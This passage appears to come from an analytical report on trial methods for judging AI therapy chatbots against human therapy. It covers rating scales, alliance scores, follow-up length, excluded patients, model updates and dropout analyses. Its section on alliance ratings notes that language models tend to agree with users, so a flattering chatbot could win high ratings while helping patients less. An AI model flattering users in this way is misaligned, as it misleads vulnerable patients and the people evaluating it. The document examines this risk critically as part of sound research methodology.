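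Twenty-two clinicians then graded anonymized transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard measure of skill in CBT. According to Limbic's summary, the models with the added software scored 43% higher than the same models without it, and higher than the therapists on every dimension. The company says 74.3% of these AI sessions scored higher than the top 10% of human sessions.

This is good evidence that the software can produce conversations that clinicians rate highly. The human benchmark is less certain. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* reports that only six therapists took part and that all sessions were by text, and therapists who normally speak to patients may do worse when they type. The graders weren't told who had written the replies, but they may have guessed, because AI text is often longer and more polished.

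In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Arthur Herbener and colleagues at Aarhus University in Denmark gave 65 students with mild to moderate distress one 30-minute session with a CBT chatbot. Trained graduate students graded the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, on which 40 points out of 66 is the usual threshold for competence. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the chatbot averaged 38.1 points, against 40.3 for human therapists across 18 earlier studies. The chatbot's score did not differ significantly from the scores in the six best of those studies, but this doesn't show that it was noninferior to the therapists in them.

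The average also hides how much the chatbot's sessions varied, since only 30 of the 65 reached the threshold. The chatbot did better than the human therapists on general skills such as warmth, and worse on techniques specific to CBT, such as finding the beliefs behind a problem. The graders knew they were reading a chatbot's work, and the human scores came from other studies with other patients and graders. The two studies differ in the software, the graders and the human benchmark, any of which could explain why Limbic's AI did so much better.

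Session grades can stand in for recovery only if a treatment that raises the grade by a given amount predictably improves symptoms, and if that relationship is the same for chatbots and human therapists. Researchers cannot assume this. A therapist's skill may help partly because the patient feels accountable to someone, and a chatbot could earn the same grade without creating that feeling. Herbener himself told Dolan that skill in delivering therapy is different from clinical effectiveness.

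Rollwage and colleagues looked for a link with recovery in the records of 8,920 people who used Limbic's app outside the trial. Over about 10 weeks, 52% of those with the most exposure to the added software recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. But these people weren't randomized to different amounts of exposure. Some were also seeing therapists in the English health service, and the software is most active in structured sessions, which more motivated people may be more likely to finish.

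The randomized trial of Limbic Care is a reason for caution about this figure. There too, people who did more of the app's structured sessions had a larger fall in anxiety, but the app group as a whole did no better than the workbook group. Too few people may have tried these sessions, since the researchers' comparison included only 94 who had. To find out, the researchers could randomize people to an app with or without the structured sessions and measure symptoms.

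Studies that measure only the quality of replies are common in this field. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review, found 10 studies of language models in treatment support, half of which used written case descriptions. Such studies are useful for identifying bad chatbots cheaply before a trial.

### Ratings of the relationship

Telehealth researchers have also measured the therapeutic alliance, because a screen might weaken the relationship between patient and therapist. *Therapeutic alliance in videoconferencing psychotherapy compared to psychotherapy in person* (2024) pooled 18 publications. Patients' ratings differed by −0.09 standard deviations (95% interval −0.26 to 0.07) and therapists' ratings by 0.04 (−0.17 to 0.25). Neither difference was significant, and neither interval includes a very large loss. These estimates are much more precise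 than the alliance result in *Real-time telehealth versus face-to-face management* (Scott, Bakhit and Greenwood, 2022), where the interval three months into follow-up ran from −0.51 to 0.59.

Even in human therapy, a strong alliance doesn't guarantee recovery. In the Hawaii trial, patients rated the alliance highly in both groups (4.5 in person and 4.6 by video), yet about 70% of those interviewed after treatment still had PTSD.

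The same questionnaire means something different when the "therapist" is software. A human therapist also has a view of the relationship, and researchers can ask for it, as many of the video studies did. A chatbot has no such view, so the score reflects only the user's side. It is still useful to know whether users felt understood and thought the exercises suited their goals.

A high alliance score could also mislead because language models tend to agree with their users, and people may like a chatbot that never contradicts them. CBT depends partly on questioning what patients believe, so a more agreeable chatbot could earn a higher alliance score and help patients less. Limbic reports that users rated its AI on a par with human therapists, and the Therabot team reports ratings like those of psychotherapy outpatients. Either result could come from good therapy or from flattery.

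Alliance scores could stand in for recovery only if chatbots that score higher also relieve symptoms more in randomized trials. To show this, researchers would need several such trials of different chatbots, including some that challenge their users. Until then, alliance is better used as a secondary outcome that helps explain a result on symptoms.

### How long to keep measuring

Many chatbot trials stop measuring after two to eight weeks, but results can change a good deal after that. In the Charleston trial of exposure with behavioral activation, average scores on the Beck Anxiety Inventory, another self-report questionnaire, changed as follows.

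| Time of assessment | In person | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 24.1 | 23.8 |
| After treatment | 19.5 | 17.9 |
| 3 months later | 20.3 | 21.1 |
| 12 months later | 21.4 | 22.8 |

The video group was 1.6 points better off than the in-person group just after treatment. At 12 months it was 1.4 points worse off and had lost most of its improvement. The difference between the groups was not significant, but a chatbot's benefit could fade in the same way, and a trial that ended with the treatment would not detect the loss.

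Differences can also shrink or disappear over time. *In-office, in-home, and telehealth cognitive processing therapy for posttraumatic stress disorder* (Peterson, Mintz and colleagues, 2022) found differences between the three formats on a self-report PTSD questionnaire just after treatment that had disappeared by six months. In Gahm's trial, the advantage of in-person therapy for depression more than halved in three months.

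Noninferiority is easier to show at a late assessment, which is a problem if it is the only one. By then, people who did badly with the chatbot may have found a therapist, or both groups may have drifted back to where they would have been without treatment. If the chatbot left people more depressed for four months and they then caught up with the comparison group, a trial with only a late assessment would miss the harm.

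A chatbot should have to meet the noninferiority margin at the end of treatment and again at least six months later, as the PTSD trials required of video therapy. If a clinic plans to use it in place of a therapist, 12 months is a better minimum, as Egede and colleagues used for depression. Researchers should count the time from randomization, because a course of therapy ends while a chatbot may stay on the patient's phone. They should also record any other treatment patients receive during the trial.

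## Whether the trial matches the people and the product in use

A chatbot trial can have a fair comparison, a justified margin and a sensitive questionnaire and still mislead a clinic. The clinic may treat people whom the researchers excluded, or use a newer version of the chatbot without the staff who supervised the version tested.

### Whom the telehealth trials left out

Much of the evidence on video therapy comes from American veterans and military personnel. Egede, Gahm, Morland, Acierno and Yuen all recruited from these groups, and nearly all of Egede's patients were men. In the ieso study of an AI anxiety program, 80% of participants were women.

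Evidence on less common conditions is limited. *Telehealth Versus Face-to-face Psychotherapy for Less Common Mental Health Conditions* (Greenwood, Krzyzaniak and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomized trials that compared therapy by telephone or video with similar therapy in person. It left depression, anxiety and PTSD to separate reviews. It included 12 trials, ten in the United States and two in the United Kingdom, with 931 patients in total. Two trials, with a total of 122 patients, treated addiction, and one treated eating disorders. The rest covered problems such as tics in children, poorly controlled diabetes in teenagers and distress in people with cancer.

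No trial on schizophrenia or bipolar disorder met the review's inclusion criteria. Those criteria may explain part of the gap, because they excluded hospital patients and people seeing a psychiatrist, who are more likely to have these illnesses. Some of the included trials also had strict exclusions. The eating disorder trial, with 128 patients, turned away people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The two addiction trials accepted people who also had other illnesses, but both trials were small.

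Just after treatment, symptoms in the telehealth and in-person groups differed by an average of 0.05 standard deviations (95% interval −0.17 to 0.27). The interval includes a loss of up to 0.27 with telehealth, slightly more than the 0.24 that Cuijpers and colleagues thought would matter to patients. The average also combines very different conditions, so a clinic can't use it to predict how people with bulimia would do over video.

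Even careful screening misses some people at risk, such as the patient in Gahm's trial who had understated his suicidal thoughts.

### Whom the chatbot studies enrolled

The chatbot studies had similar exclusions. Palmer and colleagues' study of the ieso program had the longest list. *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Woebot for mothers of young babies against a waitlist.

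| Study | People enrolled | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| ieso program | UK adults with generalized anxiety and a GAD-7 score of 8 or more | PHQ-9 of 16 or more; psychotic or personality disorder; autism; intellectual disability; PTSD, obsessive-compulsive or panic disorder; significant risk of harm |
| Stockholm trial of AI feedback | Adults with social anxiety | PHQ-9 of 20 or more; significant suicide risk; a suicide attempt in the last three months; other psychological treatment |
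| Kai | Israeli students aged 18 to 32 with psychological distress | Severe psychiatric disorder; other psychotherapy |
| Woebot after childbirth | Mothers aged 16 or over with a baby under three months | Any history of psychotic or bipolar disorder; suicidal thoughts or substance use in the last year; pregnancy loss in the last 18 months |

These rules are sensible for early studies, because software that misses a warning sign could endanger a suicidal person. But they leave out many of the patients for whom a therapist's judgment matters most. The average starting PHQ-9 score was 8.0 in the ieso study, 8.8 in Stockholm and 7.9 in the Kai trial, all below the usual clinical cutoff of 10. At least one person in Stockholm began with a score of 24 despite the limit, perhaps because the score rose after screening.

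The Therabot trial enrolled people with more severe depression than the ieso study did. By the earlier calculation, participants given Therabot began with an average PHQ-9 score of about 15.5, just under the ieso limit, so a large share of them could not have joined that study. Heinz and his co-authors still called for larger clinical samples to confirm that their results apply more widely.

The ieso exclusions reflect the program's focus on anxiety. Depression scores fell by 1.6 points among all 299 people enrolled and by 1.0 among similar patients waiting for treatment, a difference that was not significant. Scores fell by 2.7 points among matched patients who had face-to-face CBT. A clinic therefore shouldn't take the claim that the program matches CBT for anxiety as applying to depression, even mild depression.

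The samples were also narrow in other ways. In the ieso study, 89% of participants were white, three of the 299 were Black, and about two-thirds had a degree. Palmer and colleagues tried to recruit more widely, including by advertising in a men's sports magazine, with little success. They note that their sample resembles the people who already use therapy in the UK. That makes the result more useful to an existing therapy service but weakens the argument that such a program would reach people who don't currently get therapy.

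In the Stockholm trial, 83% of participants already used AI, and 60% had been to university. Hlynsson and colleagues warn that their recruitment material, which mentioned AI, may have attracted people willing to receive AI feedback. Even so, about half of participants said they would prefer feedback from a human therapist, and 13% preferred AI.

### How many people never enter the trial

Eligibility criteria explain only part of the difference between a trial's participants and a clinic's patients. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* reports a London trial that offered Wysa to people waiting for Talking Therapies. Researchers screened 2,161 patients and invited 625. Only 99 consented, and 76 (3.5% of those screened) entered the trial. The people who accepted were probably more interested in using an app than those who refused.

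In the Kai trial, 977 of the 1,032 students assessed took part, about 95%. But only students who had expressed interest in psychological support were assessed, so the high rate doesn't make the sample more representative. To judge whether the participants resemble the chatbot's future users, a clinic needs to know how many people heard about the study and ignored it, which researchers can rarely count.

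Online recruitment can also bring in fake participants. In the Woebot trial, participants could earn up to $175 in gift cards. Ajayi and her co-authors noticed a sudden rise in sign-ups, several from the same internet addresses, and consent forms completed implausibly fast. They removed the fraudulent accounts before randomization. If such accounts stay in a noninferiority trial, they bring the two groups' average scores closer together, because whoever fills in the questionnaires gets neither treatment.

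### The same chatbot with a different mix of patients

The loss from replacing a therapist may depend on how ill the patient is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot leaves people with mild depression 0.3 points worse off on the PHQ-9 than a therapist would, and people with severe depression 3 points worse off. The average loss, D, is then:

**D = p₁D₁ + p₂D₂**

The average loss is D = p₁D₁ + p₂D₂, where D₁ and D₂ are the losses for people with mild and severe depression, and p₁ and p₂ are their shares of the patients. If D₁ is 0.3 points and D₂ is 3 points, D is 0.57 points in a trial where 90% of participants have mild depression and 1.65 points in a clinic where half the patients have severe depression. The chatbot could therefore meet a 1-point margin in the trial and greatly exceed it in the clinic.

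If the researchers know D₁ and D₂, the clinic can put its own shares into the formula. But if they excluded everyone with severe depression, they have no estimate of D₂, and if they included only a few such people, the estimate is imprecise. In a trial with 500 people per group, 10% of them with severe depression, only 50 people per group contribute to that estimate. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2 points either side of the observed difference. To get a useful estimate, researchers have to recruit more severely ill people than would otherwise join, and they need clinicians available to look after them.

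Characteristics other than severity could also matter. Shoshani and colleagues found that students who were lonely, had little social support or felt insecure in close relationships improved more with Kai. Very lonely students also used it about twice as much as those who were not. A trial that recruits mostly lonely students may overstate the benefit to people with plenty of friends.

The type of problem matters too. Kai had no detectable effect on PTSD symptoms, and Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* stresses that AI is no substitute for human treatment of complex conditions such as PTSD.

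### Two trials with new mothers

*Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports on a randomized trial with 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups across the United States. All were pregnant or had a baby younger than six months. Half got access to a generative chatbot called Rosie, and the other half joined a monthly children's book club.

After 12 months, the Rosie group scored 0.10 points higher on the GAD-7 than the book club (95% interval −0.77 to 0.96) and 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9 (−1.05 to 0.59). These intervals exclude an average benefit of much more than 1 point on either questionnaire.

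This result is weak evidence about therapy chatbots. Rosie answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development, according to a pilot study by Quynh Nguyen of the University of Maryland. The participants also had few symptoms to relieve, with median scores of 3 on the PHQ-9 and 2 on the GAD-7 at the start. The trial accepted healthy volunteers and set no minimum symptom score, according to its registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Rosie the Chatbot*. The control group also received books and could contact study staff, which may have helped them.

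The estimate for more serious depression is much less precise. Moderate to severe depression was 1.28 times as common in the Rosie group, with an interval from 0.70 to 2.36, so Rosie could have made it nearly a third less common or more than twice as common.

Rosie's result contrasts with Therabot's, but the trials differed in the chatbot, the participants' symptoms, the comparison group and the length of follow-up, so nobody can tell from them which difference mattered. They do show why "AI chatbots improve mental health" is too broad a claim to test. A developer who wants to offer a chatbot to new mothers needs a trial of that chatbot with new mothers who have the symptoms it is supposed to treat.

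The Woebot trial is closer to that. Ajayi and her co-authors randomized 267 mothers, 97 of whom had raised depression scores at the start. Among those 97, scores fell by 0.7 points with Woebot and did not change in the waitlist group, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. In the 2017 trial, students who used an earlier version of Woebot did 0.44 standard deviations better than students given an e-book.

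This result doesn't show that Woebot works less well for new mothers than for students. With only 97 people, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.24 standard deviations worse than the waitlist to 0.56 better, which includes the students' result. The sponsor had stopped enrollment after 296 people had consented, instead of the planned 450, partly because the trial had met its target for participants from underrepresented groups. A diverse sample makes a trial relevant to more people, but the trial still needs enough participants to measure the effect.

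### The people behind the software

In most of these studies, staff did work that a cheap consumer app would not include. In Stockholm, a language model drafted feedback on patients' written homework about once a week, and a psychologist checked the drafts but changed none of them.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the review is unnecessary. If a reviewer corrects none of n messages, the data are still compatible with a true correction rate of up to about 3/n. The 88 people in the AI groups could have received at most 792 messages over nine weeks, which puts that upper limit at about 0.4%, or higher if they received fewer. At that rate, a service that sends 100,000 messages a week would send nearly 400 that needed correction. The calculation also assumes that the psychologist would have spotted every problem, and it applies only to feedback for people without a significant suicide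 risk. Hlynsson and colleagues say that applying their results to AI feedback without a reviewer goes beyond what they tested.

The model in Stockholm also had a much narrower task than a chatbot. It responded to homework, so it didn't have to handle a conversation that turned into a crisis late at night.

Clinicians at ieso spent 1.6 hours with each participant, about two-thirds of it on an assessment before the program began and most of the rest on a discharge appointment. That total excludes research coordinators' fortnightly calls to every participant. Staff also sent reminders to people who fell behind and reported any signs of risk to a clinician.

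The assessment before treatment determined who received the program. It took an average of 66 minutes per person, but clinicians still later withdrew ten participants for reasons related to the exclusion criteria or their suitability for the program. If a company offers the same software to anyone who downloads it, some users will be people the clinicians would have sent elsewhere.

Kai had a support team available at all hours, and clinicians reviewed flagged messages and could step in. In the Woebot trial, when software detected worrying language, it showed the user a list of emergency contacts and hotlines. Study staff would also have called 911 for anyone who reported current suicidal thoughts in the screening questions.

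Human support may also make the treatment work better. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which human guidance was slightly better than automated guidance at relieving symptoms and keeping people in treatment. Palmer and colleagues report that their program's advantage over waiting was 0.8 standard deviations among everyone enrolled, compared with an average of 0.26 for mental health apps without human support. They credit part of the difference to their staff. That is plausible, but the studies behind the two figures also differed in patients and methods, so how much the staff contributed is unknown.

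Researchers could measure the effect of the calls and reviews by giving everyone the same chatbot and randomly assigning half to receive that support as well. Without such a comparison, a clinic that cuts the support to save money can't assume that the trial's result still holds. It should either keep the level of support used in the trial or test the cheaper version.

Some participants were also paid to use the software. The ieso participants could earn up to £60 in vouchers, depending partly on how many modules they completed. Gallagher reports that Rosie users earned 50 cents per question, up to $45. Palmer and her co-authors acknowledge that payment may have encouraged people to stick with the program. Paying people to fill in questionnaires is less of a problem, because it improves the data without directly changing how much treatment they get.

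Therabot's results don't extend to AI companions, even those built on a similar language model. In *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025), Heinz and his co-authors describe AI companions as "not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms".

### When the model changes

Video therapy also changed after its trials, but picture quality improved, so Egede's results probably hold for modern calls. A new language model, however, could be better in most conversations and worse in a few important ones. For example, it might be warmer but quicker to agree with a patient's distorted beliefs.

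The AI model changed during two of the studies. The Stockholm team used an OpenAI model they call "o4" for the first weeks and GPT-5.1 after that. OpenAI's public models included o4-mini and GPT-4o, so it's unclear which model "o4" refers to. Because the team analyzed all the AI feedback together, their result combines the two models. By the time they published it in October 2026, OpenAI had released newer models.

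The ieso team updated its software partway through enrollment, with the agreement of its ethics committee. The update fixed bugs, improved the introductory module and replaced some of the AI models. Only the last 60 of the 299 participants were offered it. Palmer and her co-authors included the software version in their statistical models, but this can't show that the two versions worked equally well. With so few people on the new version, the 95% interval for the difference in anxiety improvement extends about 1.5 points either way, which is most of the study's 1.8-point margin.

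The team recorded ten software faults, nine of them before the update. But about 80% of the participants had enrolled by then, so eight would probably have come before the update even if it had fixed nothing.

Ideally, researchers freeze the chatbot for the whole trial and report the exact model, its instructions and its settings. If they have to change it, they should keep randomizing people to the therapist group throughout, so that they can compare each version with therapy patients who enrolled in the same months. Comparing early chatbot users with late ones would mix up the effect of the new version with changes in the season or in who was enrolling.

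### Testing the new version against the old one

Drug developers use bridging studies to extend existing trial results to a new population or a new form of a drug. In a bridging study of a chatbot whose model has changed, researchers would randomize people to the old or new version and measure symptoms as in the original trial, to test whether the new version keeps enough of the old version's benefit.

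Let D again be the old version's average symptom score minus the therapists', and let E be the new version's average score minus the old version's. The new version's loss compared with a therapist is then D + E. If a developer tests only whether E is small after each update, small losses could add up, as in a chain of noninferiority trials. The limit should therefore apply to D + E.

Suppose the original trial had a margin of 1 point on the PHQ-9, and the 95% interval for D was −0.9 to 0.7. The strict approach subtracts the upper end, 0.7, from the margin, which leaves 0.3 points for the new version. If the standard deviation is 5, a trial with 90% power would then need about 5,800 people per group.

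Combining the results of the two trials, much as the FDA's method combines old and new data, requires far fewer people. Suppose the bridging study has 1,000 people per group and finds the new version 0.1 points worse than the old one, with an interval from about −0.3 to 0.5. The estimate of D was −0.1, so the estimate of D + E is 0. Combining the half-widths of the two intervals gives √(0.8² + 0.44²), or about 0.9 points, so the upper end of the interval for D + E is about 0.9, just inside the margin. Neither group needs therapists, so this study costs much less than a new trial against human therapy.

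A bridging study, which compares a chatbot's new version with the one already tested, assumes that the old version would still do as well against therapists as it did in the original trial. That is doubtful if the chatbot's users have changed since then. The study also needs assay sensitivity, which requires an untreated group or other evidence that the old version still works. Because the old version must still be running, a developer that rents its model from another company, and may lose access to it, should arrange to keep the tested version until the comparison is finished.

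Average symptom scores would also miss a rare but dangerous change, such as a worse response to someone in crisis. Before enrolling anyone, the developer can send the same test messages to both versions and have clinicians compare the replies without knowing which version produced them. The test should include messages typical of people the original trial excluded, such as those who are suicidal or psychotic, because they may use the product anyway. Bad replies are enough reason to stop the update, but this test can't prove that patients will recover.

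Replacing a chatbot's language model probably requires a trial of 2,000 people, but correcting a spelling mistake doesn't. Developers can decide in advance which changes require which tests, as they do in the change-control plans that the FDA accepts for some medical devices. If they decide after seeing how the new version performs, they have an incentive to call every change minor.

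## Handling people who drop out

Some people who drop out of a trial stop the treatment but keep answering questionnaires, so researchers still learn how they did. Others stop answering too, and their scores are missing. In the trial of home video therapy by Gahm and colleagues, 32.2% of patients did not complete all eight sessions. In the ieso study of an AI anxiety program, 32.1% of users never filled in the final questionnaires. When the noninferiority margin is only a point or two, how researchers account for a third of the sample can decide the result.

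### How dropout hides a loss

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, and an intention-to-treat analysis keeps them alike by including everyone who was assigned. In a superiority trial this is also the cautious choice, because people who abandon a treatment bring the two groups' averages closer, which makes a benefit harder to show. The FDA warns that in a noninferiority trial the same effect helps the developer, who is trying to show that the averages are close.

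Suppose, with invented numbers, that therapy lowers PHQ-9 scores by 8 points and a chatbot by 5 among people who stick with them. Let q be the share of each group that quits at once, and assume that quitters improve by 2 points whichever group they were in. Then:

**Measured loss = (1 − q) × loss among people who stay**

If 40% of each group quit, the therapy group improves by an average of 5.6 points and the chatbot group by 3.8. The difference between the groups shrinks from 3 points to 1.8, so a large enough trial with a 2-point margin could find the chatbot noninferior.

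Switching treatments has a similar effect. A chatbot user who isn't improving may start seeing a therapist, whose help then improves the chatbot group's average. In the ieso study, 91 of the 299 participants had been referred for therapy and could leave for a human therapist at any time. In its draft guideline, the European Medicines Agency says researchers should not count scores after a switch to the comparison treatment as if the switch hadn't happened. It also warns about extra medication. If chatbot users start antidepressants more often than therapy patients do, the drugs may make up for a weaker treatment.

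Researchers also have to decide how to handle missing scores. A simple method, last observation carried forward, uses each person's latest recorded score as their final one, so someone who leaves after the first questionnaire counts as not having improved. If 30% of each group in the invented trial left that early, the average improvements would be 5.6 and 3.5 points, and the 3-point loss would look like 2.1 points. If more people left the chatbot group than the therapy group, the method could instead exaggerate the loss. It also treats guessed scores as measured ones, which usually makes the confidence interval too narrow.

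### Why removing them is not safer

A per-protocol analysis leaves out the people who quit, so their results can't shrink the measured difference between treatments. But people don't quit at random, so those who remain in one group may no longer resemble those who remain in the other.

Suppose a trial has 100 people in each group, half of them easy to treat and half hard to treat. The easy ones improve by 8 points with either treatment. The hard ones improve by 5 points with a therapist and by 2 with a chatbot. The average improvement is 6.5 points with therapy and 5 with the chatbot, so the chatbot is 1.5 points worse. Now suppose 40 of the 50 hard-to-treat chatbot users drop out because it isn't helping, while all the therapy patients stay. The remaining 60 chatbot users improve by an average of 7 points, so the per-protocol analysis shows the chatbot ahead by half a point.

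European practice has been to require both analyses because either one can mislead. EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, described the existing guidance as requiring similar conclusions from both. Reporting guidelines also ask researchers to state which analyses they ran. Agreement between the two analyses is reassuring, but both can be wrong in the same direction.

The European draft would change this practice by recommending that the analysis usually include all randomized patients and that researchers generally avoid using per-protocol sets by default. A bias that makes the treatments look more similar is harmless if the new treatment is better, because it only hides some of the advantage. Researchers can't know this in advance, so the draft recommends methods that remain reliable if the new treatment is worse. For most main analyses, this rules out filling in both groups'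 missing data from the same set of scores.

### Both analyses in the home video trial

Gahm and colleagues reported both analyses. They assigned 62 patients to video therapy at home and 59 to therapy in the office. In the home group, 16 withdrew, three were out of contact by the end and three never began. In the office group, nine withdrew, five were out of contact by the end and three never began. That left 40 home patients and 42 office patients who completed all eight sessions. Five home patients who had stopped early still came to the assessment after treatment.

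The table shows the differences in improvement in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that home video did worse, and the margin was 0.50.

| Outcome | Intention-to-treat (90% interval) | Per-protocol (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness after treatment | 0.40 (0.12 to 0.68) | 0.47 (0.16 to 0.78) |
| Depression after treatment | 0.36 (0.06 to 0.66) | 0.40 (0.09 to 0.71) |
| Hopelessness three months later | 0.28 (−0.01 to 0.58) | 0.34 (0.02 to 0.67) |
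| Depression three months later | 0.16 (−0.16 to 0.48) | 0.22 (−0.11 to 0.54) |

Neither analysis showed noninferiority just after treatment. Three months later, home video would have met the noninferiority criterion for depression in the intention-to-treat analysis but not in the per-protocol analysis. With a 95% interval, it would not have met the criterion in either analysis, because the upper end of the intention-to-treat interval would be about 0.54.

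The gap is wider per protocol in every row. This looks like the dilution described above, but the average scores suggest that differences between the groups before treatment could also explain it. Just after treatment, the home group scored about 2 points worse than the office group on the BDI-II in both analyses. Before treatment, the home group was 2.1 points less depressed than the office group among all patients, and 3.0 points less depressed among completers. Removing the dropouts therefore made the groups less alike at the start, and the office completers had more room to improve.

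The researchers' intention-to-treat analysis used a statistical model that estimates each group's course from all available scores. The model is sound if the data are "missing at random", meaning that the recorded information accounts for any link between whether a score is missing and what it would have been. Gahm and colleagues found no link between dropout and starting scores, and a nonsignificant difference in dropout between the groups (35.5% at home, 28.8% in the office). These are sensible checks, but they can't show how the missing patients were doing when they stopped answering.

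### Stating the effect in advance

People disagree over the two analyses partly because they want to answer different questions. A clinic manager may want to know the average outcome when the clinic offers people a chatbot, including those who give up on it. A patient who intends to finish may want to know how well it works for people who finish.

Statisticians now ask researchers to define an estimand, a precise statement of the effect they want to estimate. An estimand specifies the treatments, population, outcome, summary measure and handling of "intercurrent events", according to *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, a tutorial for mental health researchers. Intercurrent events occur after treatment begins and affect what the outcome means, such as quitting treatment or starting a new drug.

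For a chatbot trial, an estimand might be the difference in average PHQ-9 scores 12 weeks after randomization between adults offered the chatbot and adults offered CBT. It would cover patients whom a clinic would normally refer for CBT, whether or not they finish treatment. Counting people's scores regardless of what they did is called a treatment policy strategy. A hypothetical strategy instead estimates what the scores would have been if some event, such as seeing an outside therapist, had not happened. *Handling intercurrent events and missing data in non-inferiority trials*, a case study of a tuberculosis trial, discusses both strategies and notes that rescue medication can bias a result toward noninferiority.

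Morgan, White and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the Estimands Framework to Non‐Inferiority Trials*, argue that the main threat comes from events that happen in the trial but would not happen in practice, and recommend a hypothetical strategy for them. If 40% of users would abandon a chatbot in ordinary use, the analysis should count their quitting as part of its effect. But if they quit because the study's server kept failing, counting it would overstate how much worse than therapy a working chatbot is.

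It can be hard to tell whether a disruption is an accident of the trial or part of the treatment being tested. For about two and a half months in 2013, a change in the Army's network security blocked the video software that the home patients in Gahm's trial needed. The researchers thought any health system with a secured network could have similar trouble. If so, a fair test of home video should include that trouble.

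Statisticians also disagree about how useful hypothetical estimates are. Troxel and colleagues object that these estimates are often of limited value because the scenario they assume did not occur. *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* replies that a scenario that did not occur can still be relevant, and that treatment policy estimates mix the treatment's own effect with the effects of whatever patients did afterwards. Both points are fair, but the treatment policy estimate should come first for a clinic that wants to replace therapists, because the clinic will also be responsible for the people who quit. A hypothetical estimate that removes the effect of outside therapy is a necessary second check.

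A treatment policy estimate requires scores from people who have quit. Researchers therefore have to keep sending questionnaires to people who have deleted the app, and they need to plan for this before the trial.

### Two answers from the ieso study

Palmer and colleagues gave 299 people with generalized anxiety a phone program of six modules and 16 sessions, to be completed within nine weeks. It combined mostly prewritten conversations with videos and worksheets. The median participant spent about six hours on it. The app collected GAD-7 scores at the start of each module, and participants filled in questionnaires at the end. The company paid for the study, and 18 of the 20 authors worked for it or its subsidiaries.

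Three experienced CBT therapists decided in advance how much of the program a person needed to complete to benefit: the first three modules and the questionnaires that open the fourth. The per-protocol analysis included the 169 people who completed that much and also filled in the final questionnaires. The intention-to-treat analysis included all 299. For the 96 without final scores, the researchers carried forward each person's last available score.

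The comparison groups came from the records of Talking Therapies patients. The table shows the difference in GAD-7 improvement in points, where a positive number means the program did worse. The noninferiority margin was 1.8 points.

| Compared with | Per-protocol (95% interval) | Intention-to-treat (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for treatment | −5.5 (−6.4 to −4.5) | −3.5 (−4.4 to −2.7) |
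| Face-to-face CBT | −1.0 (−1.9 to −0.1) | 0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) |
| Typed CBT | 0.1 (−0.7 to 1.0) | 1.2 (0.4 to 2.0) |

The program was noninferior to face-to-face CBT in both the intention-to-treat and per-protocol analyses. Against typed CBT, it was noninferior only in the per-protocol analysis (P < 0.001, compared with P = 0.06 by intention to treat). The intention-to-treat interval for the difference was 0.4 to 2.0, which excludes zero, so the program did worse than typed CBT among everyone enrolled, but it is unclear whether it did worse by more than the margin.

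Removing people who had not followed the plan raised the program's average improvement from 5.4 to 7.4 points, compared with a rise from 6.6 to 7.5 for typed CBT and from 6.0 to 6.4 for face-to-face CBT. Different definitions of following the plan probably explain part of the program's larger gain. The typed CBT service recorded who had completed treatment, but the face-to-face service did not, so anyone who had attended between two and 12 face-to-face sessions counted as having followed the protocol. The comparison therefore kept people who quit face-to-face therapy after two sessions but excluded people who quit the program after two modules.

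Palmer and colleagues point to a difference in the other direction. Therapy patients who recovered and finished after a few sessions stayed in their group, but a program user who felt better after two modules and left would have been excluded. It isn't clear which effect was larger. The researchers also suggest that a more engaging program could bring the results for all users closer to the per-protocol results. That will happen only if the people who left would have improved as much as those who stayed, but some may have left because the program wasn't helping them.

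The average improvement held up a month later among the 210 people who answered a follow-up questionnaire, but the other 89 did not answer.

### How wrong would the missing scores have to be?

A tipping-point analysis varies the assumed values of the missing scores until the conclusion changes. Readers can then judge whether those values are plausible.

The 96 people without final scores were 32.1% of the program group. If their true final scores were δ points worse, on average, than the scores carried forward, the group's average would be 0.321 × δ points worse, and so would both ends of the confidence interval:

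**New upper end = old upper end + 0.321 × δ**

This method is approximate because it treats the corrected scores as exact. The table applies it to the intention-to-treat results. The program is noninferior where the upper end of the confidence interval is below 1.8.

| True final scores of the 96, compared with the carried-forward ones | Upper end against face-to-face CBT | Upper end against typed CBT |
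|---|---|---|
| 2 points better | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 1 point better | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| The same | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 1 point worse | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 2 points worse | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The result against face-to-face CBT would change from noninferior to inconclusive if the participants with missing data were about 1.2 points worse than assumed. The result against typed CBT would change from inconclusive to noninferior if they were about 0.6 points better than assumed. Both are small differences on a 21-point scale.

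The people who dropped out may have improved or got worse. At least 59 of the 299 participants never reached the questionnaires at the start of the second module. Unless they filled in the final questionnaires, their last score dated from before they had used the program, so the analysis counted them as not having improved. Yet patients who were only waiting for treatment improved by 1.9 points, so some of the 59 probably improved too. On the other hand, people whose anxiety was getting worse may have been the least willing to fill in another questionnaire.

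The FDA suggests a cautious approach in which missing data are filled in on the assumption that the new treatment is inferior. A rough version for this study adds the full 1.8-point margin to each carried-forward score. The upper end of the confidence interval for the comparison with face-to-face CBT then rises to about 2.0, and the program no longer meets the test for noninferiority. The assumption is harsh, but the calculation shows that the intention-to-treat result depends on a neutral or favorable guess about the 96 people who dropped out.

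A complete analysis would also vary the assumed scores of patients who quit therapy. Talking Therapies collects a GAD-7 score at every session, so the records contain these patients' last scores but don't show how they were a month later. If they kept improving, the program's loss would be larger than the table suggests.

### What matching cannot adjust for

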